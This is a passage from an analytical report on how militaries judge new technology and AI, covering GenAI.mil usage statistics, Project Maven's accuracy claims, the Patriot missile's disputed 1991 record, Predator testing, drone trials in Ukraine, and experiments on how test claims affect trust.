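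Agencies that chose Claude also risked having to redo their work with another product, even if their pilots had succeeded. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the model within six months.

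### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest experiment with general-purpose models is GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models for office work and other tasks. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, opening them to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Such testing can show whether the service protects information, but it doesn't measure whether the service improves anyone's work.

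Officials mostly describe the platform's success by its number of users, but the reported figures conflict. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1.5 million daily users in June. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about 500,000 used generative AI "pretty much every day". If he is right, the June figure probably counted everyone who had ever logged in.

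That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for the platform's whole history. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they count different things, such as people and accounts.

The starting figure is also doubtful. Constantin says the platform grew from 80,000 users at its launch, but Mazol gave that number as the number of people in the department using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, almost a year earlier. Those people were using tools that the military had built itself.

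Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because Pentagon leaders have urged staff to use the platform, and the department has told its organisations to fund AI according to usage and impact metrics. A manager whose budget depends on usage can raise the count by asking everyone to log in. Heavy use also takes computing capacity, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the department lacks. He said it needs to match the size of its models to the job.

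There is little public evidence about the effects of this use. By April 2026, staff had created 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, but this figure also measures activity rather than results. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one task, writing reports for Congress, whose results the Pentagon could measure. The Pentagon could record how many hours each report takes and how often reports arrive late, and ask congressional staff to grade a mix of AI-assisted and ordinary reports without knowing which is which.

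A GenAI.mil task force is reworking procedures in the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, as Collins (2026) explains in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. This work is a more promising source of evidence. If the task force measures how long a procedure takes before changing it, it will have the baseline that the British trials lacked.

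### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with a demonstration. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted to use AI to analyse drone video, and Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked to see it done. According to Lawfare, a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Work was impressed and approved the project in April 2017. The demonstration was enough because Work only had to decide whether the idea deserved money and staff.

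Maven's algorithms reached the field by the end of the year. After a week of combat trials, they could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The project led to the Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It combines drone video, satellite images and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and marks possible targets. A user can then compare the available weapons and order a strike without switching to another program.

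The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed the system for artillery in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Breaking Defense described the corps's early work as a pilot. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers used satellite images and algorithms to find an inflatable tank and passed its position to a Marine missile system. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that this took more than 12 hours and that the corps later cut the time to under a minute. The faster time does not show that the positions were correct.

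*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps worked in 90-day cycles. Developers changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and both could see what had failed. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by how efficiently his troops handled targets rather than by whether the developers had met software milestones. The pilot was better than most in this respect because it measured something close to mission results.

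The system then spread quickly:

| Date | Users | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Thousands planned, at five combatant commands | Five-year contract worth up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029 |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | |
| March 2026 | | Order to make it a "program of record", with its own place in the budget |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | $2.3 billion requested for 2027, together with a related system |

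Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported plans to expand access to five commands. In 2025, officials cited "growing demand" to justify the higher ceiling, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. In October 2026 the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. The Pentagon's AI office, which took over the system in 2026, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, Newsroom America reports.

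The number of Maven Smart System users doubled after the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes Mazol as saying that people want to sign up "once they see the power of it". Their enthusiasm is good evidence that the system is more convenient than what they had before. Stanley said that analysts had previously worked with eight or nine systems, moving detections by hand from one to another. But having an account doesn't mean that someone uses the system, and even daily use doesn't show that it marks the right targets.

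The public evidence on accuracy is limited and somewhat old. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Earlier algorithms scored 80% in 2017, but the objects and images were probably different, so the lower score doesn't prove that the algorithms had become worse. Developers have also had more than two years since the 2024 results to improve them.

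Analysts check what Maven marks, so together they should be more accurate than the algorithm alone. This checking catches false alarms better than missed targets. If Maven marks a school bus as a missile launcher, an analyst can reject the label, but if it misses a launcher, an analyst who reviews only the marked objects will never see it.

The most widely quoted claim about Maven is Probasco's statement that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. Probasco based her study on interviews with people involved and a visit to one development exercise. She was investigating how the corps built the system, not how well it performed, and she doesn't define "performance" in her comparison of the two cells.

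Even if the claim is accurate, Maven may not account for all of the difference. Satellites, drones and networks improved a great deal in the 20 years between the two cells. The earlier cell also worked in a real war, while the corps was practising. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, so some of the work may have moved from soldiers to contractors. The corps could measure Maven's contribution by running the same exercise with two similar teams, only one of which uses Maven.

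The Army also hopes Maven will help soldiers make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people share the decisions equally, each has 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss an empty field, but it is very little to decide whether a building is a headquarters or a clinic. It is therefore hard to judge the quality of the decisions from their average speed unless someone also checks a sample of them.

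Other buyers have relied on the American experience. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, and planned to start using it within weeks. It called the purchase one of the fastest in its history. Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, according to Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, says the purchase covers all the country's forces. A long record with another army is better evidence than a sales demonstration. But these buyers have different sensors and data, and they would learn more from the American error rates than from the number of American users.

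The Pentagon would now find it hard to give Maven up. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The Pentagon owns the data and the interfaces, which should make it easier to change contractors, but its dispute with Anthropic showed that parts of the system are hard to replace. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, its contractors had to remove Claude, which had provided Maven's language-model functions on classified networks. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, admitted that he could not easily switch on another model. He also promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. In August a federal judge permanently blocked the declaration, according to Prior (2026), *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*.

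### What real work reveals

Pilots are worth running even when their headline figures are weak, because users run into problems that nobody thought to test for. During the work on Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and developers improved it. Laboratory tests could have revealed this fault only if someone had thought to vary the weather.

Other problems exist only in a workplace. In the Department for Business and Trade, some staff confused the paid Copilot with a free version that had different rules. Others were so worried about sensitive information that they avoided Copilot when they could have used it, and some had never read the security guidance. The Government Digital Service warns that Copilot can search everything a user has permission to open, so even when it works correctly, it may bring up files that the organisation had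 already given the user access to by mistake.

Pilots can also reveal benefits that planners did not expect. One employee with a hearing disability said that Copilot's meeting notes let them relax for a moment, and even take a sip of water, without fear of missing something. An average of minutes saved would not show this benefit, which might justify buying licences for some people but not for everyone.

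A pilot can collect such observations and still measure results. The brigade that tried our vehicle finder, for example, could have estimated how many vehicles it was missing by giving a second team 40 randomly chosen hours of video without the tool's markings. If that team found 50 vehicles and the analysts using the tool had reported 40 of them, the brigade would know that its analysts were finding roughly 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. The brigade could also have drawn lots to decide which shifts used the tool, to learn whether those shifts did better than the ones without it.

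In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to help classify and declassify military information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the department blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Counting the documents processed would measure the AI's speed but not its accuracy. To measure accuracy, the department could ask experienced reviewers to classify a random sample without seeing the AI's answers, then count separately the secrets the AI would have released and the harmless pages it would have withheld.

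## Combat use as evidence

Pilot programs use real staff and real work, but they seldom include an enemy trying to make the product fail. Combat does, and companies advertise products that have been used in it as "combat-proven". Combat is better evidence than most tests because the enemy sets the conditions and ordinary troops operate the equipment. It is usually worse in other ways, because nobody plans the number of attempts and troops under fire have little time to keep records. The people who report the results often built, bought or used the weapon, and want it to work. There is rarely a comparison group, since a commander who thinks a weapon works won't withhold it from half the troops.

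### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

The US Army first deployed the Patriot missile in 1982 to shoot down aircraft, and later modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well. In early 1991 Iraq fired about 80 Al-Husseins, lengthened versions of the Soviet Scud missile, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot crews fired at about 44 of them, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999).

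The official success rate began near 100% and fell for more than a year:

| Date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| March 1991 | Army | 45 of 47 intercepted, or 96% |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% success, with high confidence in warhead kills for only 25% |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a warhead kill for about 9% |

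Part of the fall came from a change in what officials counted. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) records that Bush, speaking at the factory of Patriot's maker, Raytheon, said that not every intercept destroyed the Scud. But six days later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told senators that Patriot's effectiveness "was proved under combat conditions".

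The crews had good reason to think they were succeeding. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays metal pellets, and it has to be within about 5 to 10 metres to have a good chance of destroying a warhead. But its fuse could set it off at up to six times that distance, and the computer would still report a "probable kill". From the ground, a near miss and a hit both looked like an explosion in the sky. The Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets.

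The Army's first detailed assessment of the Patriot's performance in the war relied mainly on two documents, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to keep itself informed during the war. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a single engineer's draft report on damage in Saudi Arabia, which covered only a third of the engagements there. The engineer spent 24 days in the country and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when troops had often filled the crater. If nobody had found damage from a warhead, the engineer assumed that a Patriot had destroyed it, although some units had not looked for damage.

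Testing that assumption required a comparison with the Scuds that no Patriot had engaged. The House committee found that some of those also broke up and landed without exploding properly. If one Scud in ten was a dud anyway, a scorer who counted every dud as a kill would credit Patriot with about four Scuds, out of the 44, that it had not touched.

Better records might have settled the matter, but the Army did not routinely attach data recorders to Patriot's ground equipment, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions. The Army office that managed the Patriot programme scored the system's performance and paid Raytheon $520,000 to help analyse the results.

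GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) counted the evidence as strong when, for example, someone had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. About 9% of engagements (four of the 44) met that standard. For another 16%, GAO found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is nearer to a minimum than to Patriot's success rate, though people often quote it as the latter, because a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead that fell into the sea or that nobody examined.

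### Theodore Postol and the television videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first compared the damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived, and found more afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but a defence that stopped 96% of Scuds should have greatly reduced the damage. He and his colleague George Lewis then studied news videos of the engagements.

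A news camera recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel about 70 metres between frames. The videos therefore could not show whether a Patriot had exploded 5 or 30 metres from a warhead, but they could show some much larger misses. Postol and Lewis measured the gap between the explosion and the Scud in the first frame that showed the explosion. They called the attempt a clear miss if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud appeared to move per frame. For other engagements, they relied on further signs of failure, such as a flash when something hit the ground.

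They scored 27 to 29 engagements, depending on whether two were duplicates, and found 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. Even if Patriot succeeded in every engagement they did not score as a failure, it had at most 18 successes out of 44, fewer than the 26 the Army claimed.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the videos were too poor to establish how many Scuds Patriot had hit. GAO based this on interviews with experts from universities, industry and the Army, and did not analyse the videos itself. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, examined Postol and Lewis's method in detail and found most of the objections to it weak, although they did not remeasure the videos either. One panel member had reservations about whether Postol and Lewis had correctly identified the warheads.

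Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), two Raytheon engineers and a physicist, replied to the panel in *Response to Science & Global Security Article “Technical Debate over Patriot Performance”*. They argued that the evidence for 12 of the failures was mainly flashes on the ground, which a heavy object can cause by hitting the ground at high speed without exploding. They also said that searchers had recovered debris with Patriot fragments or fragment holes from two of the supposed clear misses. They accepted eight engagements as failures because of extensive damage on the ground.

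Those eight failures leave at most 36 successes out of 44, and GAO's four strong cases set the minimum, so the success rate could be anywhere from 9% to 82%. In a test with 44 independent, well-recorded attempts, testers could have estimated the rate to within about 15 percentage points.

The true figure was probably towards the low end. Israel searched its impact sites faster and more thoroughly than the Americans searched those in Saudi Arabia. A former Israeli defence minister and the wartime chief of staff later said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. But even the failures Raytheon's engineers accept rule out the 96% that the Army reported to Congress.

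Both sides largely agree on how to improve studies of a new weapon's performance in war. Sullivan and colleagues recommend that the programme office and the manufacturer never be the only ones to conduct them. They also suggest sending technical staff with the weapon to collect data, so that the crew doesn't have to. Stein and colleagues say they are in "almost complete agreement" with the panel's lessons.

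### What the war did establish

Combat exposed particular faults in Patriot much better than it measured the system's overall success. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong part of the sky. An afternoon's demonstration would not have revealed the error. The Army had learned of a loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks earlier, which suggests that good records can sometimes expose a fault before it causes deaths.

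Patriot may also have been useful even when it missed. The United States wanted to keep Israel from attacking Iraq, and *Placebo Defense* credits the nightly videos of apparent intercepts with helping to calm the Israeli public. A government could reasonably count that as a success, unless its goal was to stop missiles from hitting its cities.

The results from 1991 also don't show how well later versions work. The Army had made several upgrades to Patriot by the 2003 Iraq war, when it reportedly destroyed all nine of the ballistic missiles that posed a serious threat, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Chink in the Armor*. If the scoring was accurate, the 95% lower confidence bound on the newer version's success rate against missiles like those is about 72%.

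### Predator

Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, is the best case for putting a system into service before testing is complete. It began in 1994 as an "advanced concept technology demonstration", a project in which the Pentagon quickly built a few examples and let military users try them. It was flying over Bosnia by 1995. The command that represented the users judged it useful enough to buy more, and in 1997 it became a regular acquisition programme.

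Predator's main operational test did not take place until October 2000. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), from the Pentagon's operational test office, called Predator "not operationally effective or suitable as tested". The Air Force had already bought all 12 planned systems, each with four aircraft.

| What the Air Force wanted | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| An aircraft over the target 75% of the time, 400 nautical miles from base | Perhaps 60%, using a confusing handover procedure that a commander banned soon after the test |
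| Accurate target locations | Errors about twice as large as the requirement allowed |
| Flights of at least 20 hours | Preventive maintenance needed every 19.4 hours on average |
| Flying in less than ideal weather | Poor weather grounded the system three times |
| Seven critical data links with other systems | Only three certified |

The Air Force's testers agreed about the faults but called Predator effective, though "not without limitations and difficulties". The two offices disagreed about how much the faults mattered for the missions in the written requirements, which came from the Air Force rather than the test office.

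DOT&E also explained why Predator seemed to do better in the field. Commanders knew its limits and gave it jobs it could do, and operators had found workarounds, often cumbersome, for many of its faults. This can make a combat record look much better than a test result even if both are accurate. Suppose the weather lets an aircraft fly on 60% of days, and it finds what the commander wants on 90% of those. A commander who needs it every day will get what they want only 54% of the time, although its record over its flights is 90%.

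Weather and range restrictions cut the test's flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned. A commander did not allow the de-icing wings in the test because the programme office had found a safety problem with them. By the time of the annual report, the Air Force was using the wings on operations, although DOT&E still doubted that they were safe. So at least one of the shortcomings was partly fixed, and users had learned to tolerate others.

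However, early use did not automatically lead to repairs. Predator flew over real conflicts for much of the period between 1995 and 2000. Assessments in those years identified important faults, but many of them reappeared in the test.

AccessWDUN (2002) reports that in November 2001 a CIA Predator fired Hellfire missiles that helped destroy an al-Qaeda compound near Kabul. The president then asked for $158 million to buy 22 more Predators and upgrade the existing ones, although one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed in the previous six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* puts total losses at about 20 by early 2002 and quotes an Air Force official saying most were over enemy territory. Because Predators carried no pilot, commanders could accept losses they would not have tolerated in crewed aircraft. The Air Force kept flying Predators until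 2018.

The test report was right that the aircraft struggled in bad weather and gave inaccurate locations. The Hellfire strikes that made Predator famous used a capability the test had not covered. Supporters can fairly say that the Pentagon was right to use it early. The testers had compared Predator with its requirements, but a commander compares it with whatever else is available, and there were few other ways to watch a place for most of a day without risking a pilot.

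This case supports early use of AI only if troops can recognise the AI's limits as easily as Predator's crews could recognise rain and ice. If our vehicle finder misses a truck under a net, its users see an ordinary picture of some trees, so they don't notice the failure and can't develop a workaround.

### Testing at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine now offers its front line as a test site. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed defence technology organisation, announced the Test in Ukraine programme. Reuters reported that foreign companies would send their products and train users online, and Ukrainian forces would try the products and report back. Brave1's priorities included interceptor drones, AI-guided systems and ways to stop glide bombs.

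This arrangement avoids some of the problems with Patriot. The troops who try the product did not build it, and they gain nothing by praising a drone that doesn't work. But a company that receives a bad report has no reason to publish it, so foreign buyers may hear only about the good results. Brave1 could reduce this problem by publishing how many products its units tested and how many they wanted to keep.

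Ukraine also keeps unusually good records of successful drone strikes. Units upload videos of their hits and, once officials have checked them, receive points to spend on equipment. The videos are stronger evidence than an operator's memory, but a unit earns nothing for recording a drone that lost its signal and crashed. To estimate a success rate, officials would also need to count launches. If a unit launches 100 drones and officials confirm 30 hits, at least 30% succeeded, and the other 70 include misses, jammed drones and some hits that nobody filmed.

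Drones that succeed in the United States can perform poorly in Ukraine. Skydio, a Californian company whose drones use AI to avoid obstacles, won a US Army contest for a small reconnaissance drone in 2022. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian electronic warfare had defeated many of the drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, including Skydio's. The company's chief executive, Adam Bry, acknowledged that its earlier drone had not been very successful at the front. Skydio used what it learned there to design a new model. The Army's contest did not reproduce the jamming that Russia could use, although that does not necessarily make it a bad contest.

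In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that soldiers from Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that it tests constantly and fails often, and that this is a normal part of developing weapons. That is a good defence of a prototype, but a weaker one of a weapon that soldiers already rely on, unless they know they are helping to test it. The soldiers' complaints also do not show how well Anduril's current drones work, because the company may have fixed the faults.

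Good results from Ukraine go out of date because both sides keep changing their jammers, radio frequencies and tactics. A drone that worked in spring may fail by autumn. An AI guidance system that can follow its target after losing the radio link may stay effective longer, but the enemy can respond with smoke, nets or decoys.

### What to ask about a "combat-proven" product

Vendors have a commercial reason to advertise wartime service. Shield AI, another American company, promotes its V-BAT reconnaissance drone partly on its work in Ukraine under Russian jamming. The claim may well be true, and even one successful flight through jamming is more than many rivals could manage. But a buyer also needs to know how many flights failed and whether the version on sale is the same one used in Ukraine.

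Officials can make the same kind of claim for a product they have already bought. According to FlightGlobal, a test pilot told a conference in 2001 that Predator had "successfully completed four combat deployments". He worked in the Air Force's project office at the manufacturer's factory, though he had also flown Predator in combat. A deployment can be successful even if many of its flights fail, just as Maven's use in real operations does not show how often it marks the right targets.

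A buyer can learn more by asking the unit that used the product than by asking the company. The unit can say how many drones it received, how many reached their targets, what the jamming was like and whether it has ordered more. The buyer can also ask which jobs the unit stopped giving the product, since failures at those jobs may no longer appear in the product's record.

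## Whether demonstrations change government decisions

Most of the purchases described so far came after a demonstration. The demonstrations may have persuaded the buyers, or the buyers may have arranged demonstrations of things they had already decided to buy. A demonstration caused a purchase only if, without it, the government would have bought nothing, bought less, bought later or chosen another vendor.

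Officials may already favor a product before they see it demonstrated, so a later purchase doesn't show that the demonstration persuaded them. Suppose officials read about 100 products, like 20 of them and invite only those 20 companies to demonstrate. They later buy ten of the 20 and four of the other 80. They have bought half of the demonstrated products and 5% of the rest, but the demonstrations may not have changed anybody's mind.

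### Other reasons to buy

Sometimes officials have decided to buy before a demonstration takes place. General Ross promised to buy equipment from the Falcon Peak counter-drone exercise before he had chosen which products, and the Pentagon set up Drone Dominance to buy small attack drones. Performance at such events can determine who gets an order and how large it is, but has little effect on whether the government buys anything. Budget deadlines can have a similar effect, because an office that will lose its unspent money at the end of September has a reason to buy the best option it has seen by August.

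Lobbying and bribery, which critics alleged in the sales of the Sergeant York and the fake bomb detectors, are harder to detect. A government may also buy because it fears that a rival state will get ahead, in which case it may accept almost any plausible product.

A purchase can also depend on an official who already favors the technology. Robert Work, who approved Project Maven after a start-up's demonstration, was one of the Pentagon's leading advocates of AI beforehand and may have been looking for a reason to agree. A demonstration is still useful to such an official, who needs something to show the people who control the money.

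The Army placed its first order for the Sergeant York three months after a demonstration in which its guns reportedly aimed at the reviewing stands. If they did, that failure did not stop the order, which makes it harder to believe that a successful demonstration would have decided it.

### How to separate the causes

Dated documents are the simplest evidence of whether a demonstration changed a decision. If officials had drafted the budget request or the contract before the demonstration, the demonstration did not start the purchase, though it may have made the purchase larger. Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but people who remember being impressed may forget what else influenced them.

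Official files can also mislead, because the rules determine what officials put in them. Section 4022 allows a follow-on award without a new competition only if the prototype succeeded, so every such award should have a success on file, including any that officials would have made anyway.

A stronger method is to compare near-identical products, only some of which had a demonstration. Products that narrowly pass the Tradewinds video review are probably about as good as those that narrowly fail, so much higher later sales for those that pass would suggest that the rating matters. But this would not show that the videos persuade anyone, because an "awardable" rating also makes a product legally easier to buy.

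Chance cancellations can provide a cleaner comparison. If bad weather cancels half the demonstration flights at an exercise, the companies that lost their slots probably differ little from those that flew. Suppose 20% of the companies that flew win contracts within a year, compared with 10% of those that didn't. Demonstrating may then have doubled a company's chance of winning a contract. But a researcher would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so the data would have to come from many exercises.

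### Adoption-capacity theory

Governments that see the same demonstration often respond differently. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tries to explain why in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which sets out adoption-capacity theory. The theory covers major military innovations, meaning big changes in how leading armed forces fight. According to Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, each has a "demonstration point", when a pioneer's action first makes the innovation's full potential reasonably well known to other states. The attack on Hiroshima was the demonstration point for the nuclear bomb.

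After that point, other states may try to copy the innovation or counter it, and may also take sides for or against the pioneer. In the theory, copying depends on two requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | What makes adoption easier |
|---|---|---|
| Financial intensity | The money a state must raise, mainly because of the cost per unit | A low unit cost, or civilian uses for the same technology |
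| Organisational capital | The capacity of an armed force to change its doctrine, education and training | A broadly defined mission, money for experiments, and a recent upheaval such as a lost war |

The more money and organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer states try to adopt it and the more slowly it spreads. A state that tries will succeed only if it has enough money and can make the necessary changes. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, whereas suicide bombing is cheap but requires a lot of organisational change.

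Aircraft carriers also show that seeing an innovation first can be of little help. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it valued carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, even though carriers' capabilities were already widely known.

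Horowitz expects armed forces to adopt AI more easily where it disrupts them less. He argues that Project Maven was relatively easy to accept because software that processes drone footage does not threaten any high-status job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, first landed on one at sea in July 2013. Despite this impressive public success, the military never funded its production. Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance, though the Navy may also have simply wanted a different aircraft, since it went on to develop the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other planes.

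If every state sees the same demonstration, the demonstration can't by itself explain why some states adopt the innovation and others don't, but it could explain why they all start considering it at about the same time.

The theory is less able to explain why some states want an innovation more than others. The Yale reviewer points to North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite being very poor. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, make a similar objection to a statistical test of the theory. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups and found that newer ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, which he attributed to their greater flexibility. But 18 of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic formed after the attacks of September 2001, and may have wanted to use it from the start. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of each group's incentive to use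 suicide bombing, the theory's key variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine analyses.

Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation affects the spread of military innovations in general. Their objection matters for AI because an outsider who looks only at purchases can't tell why an army watched a demonstration and bought nothing. The army may lack the money or the staff, or it may not have been impressed.

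### Experiments on officers and officials

An experiment can separate persuasion from budgets and lobbying because researchers randomly assign who receives which information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined how claims about an adviser's testing affect trust in that adviser. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each looked at ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that this testing and training was still under way.

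Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a "tested" adviser and 4.6% of the time after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. In a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022, the claim about testing had no significant effect. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text does, for both groups, so the comparison between conditions is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.)

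Telling cadets that an adviser had been tested nearly doubled how often they changed their minds. The "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it usually makes sense to give more weight to a tested system. But a vendor who makes the same claim without evidence might get the same result.

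Senior officers have more influence than cadets over what the military adopts. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military AI system used in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The system's features varied at random so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one separately. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

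| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with humans | −0.09 |
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| Use by a rival state | No clear effect |

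The officers answered on a five-point scale with steps of 0.25, so even the best precision raised their trust by less than half a step. The prospect of many civilian deaths affected their trust almost three times as much. The last row is only weak evidence against fear of a rival as a reason to adopt AI, because an officer who distrusts a weapon may still want the United States to have it if China does.

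Experience with AI may also affect support for adopting it. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 American local officials in October 2020 and scored each official's use of AI from 0 to 3. Each extra point was associated with support about 0.24 points higher for autonomous vehicles on a five-point scale, and 0.17 points higher for autonomous surgery. Using AI may have made these officials more supportive, or those who already liked it may have used it more. The survey can't separate these explanations, and neither can a pilot program whose participants volunteered.

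None of these studies tests demonstrations directly, and experiments that show a demonstration to real military buyers are hard to find. Such an experiment would be feasible, since Giuffrida, Jääskeläinen and colleagues ran conjoint experiments, though not about AI, with more than 900 public procurement officials in Finland and Germany. Those officials reported having considerable discretion.

A researcher could give every official the same test results for our vehicle finder and also show a randomly chosen half the two-minute film of the desert convoy. If 40% of the officials who only read the results would fund the tool, compared with 55% of those who also saw the film, the difference would reflect persuasion rather than new information, because the film adds almost nothing to what the results show about the tool's reliability. A study of about 350 officials would have an 80% chance of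 detecting a difference that large.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese world champion Ke Jie in May 2017. In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, connected the victories to the Chinese military's hopes for "intelligentized" warfare, a translated Chinese term for war transformed by AI and automation.

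Chinese military writers discussed AlphaGo. *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, an article in the American foreign policy magazine The National Interest, reports that the Chinese military had traditionally learned from foreign wars but drew on a game in its thinking about AI. The article argues that AlphaGo invented strategies no human player had thought of, so AI might also find new ways to wage war. It also reports that the Joint Staff Department, which serves China's top military body, called for progress towards intelligentized command and decision-making.

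AlphaGo showed that software could beat the best humans at a very difficult strategic game, and an officer could reasonably conclude from this that AI deserved study. But its wins were almost no evidence that software could plan a military campaign with missing reports and a deceptive enemy, because Go players see the whole board and the rules never change. The AlphaDogfight simulation had a similar weakness because it gave the software its opponent's exact position.

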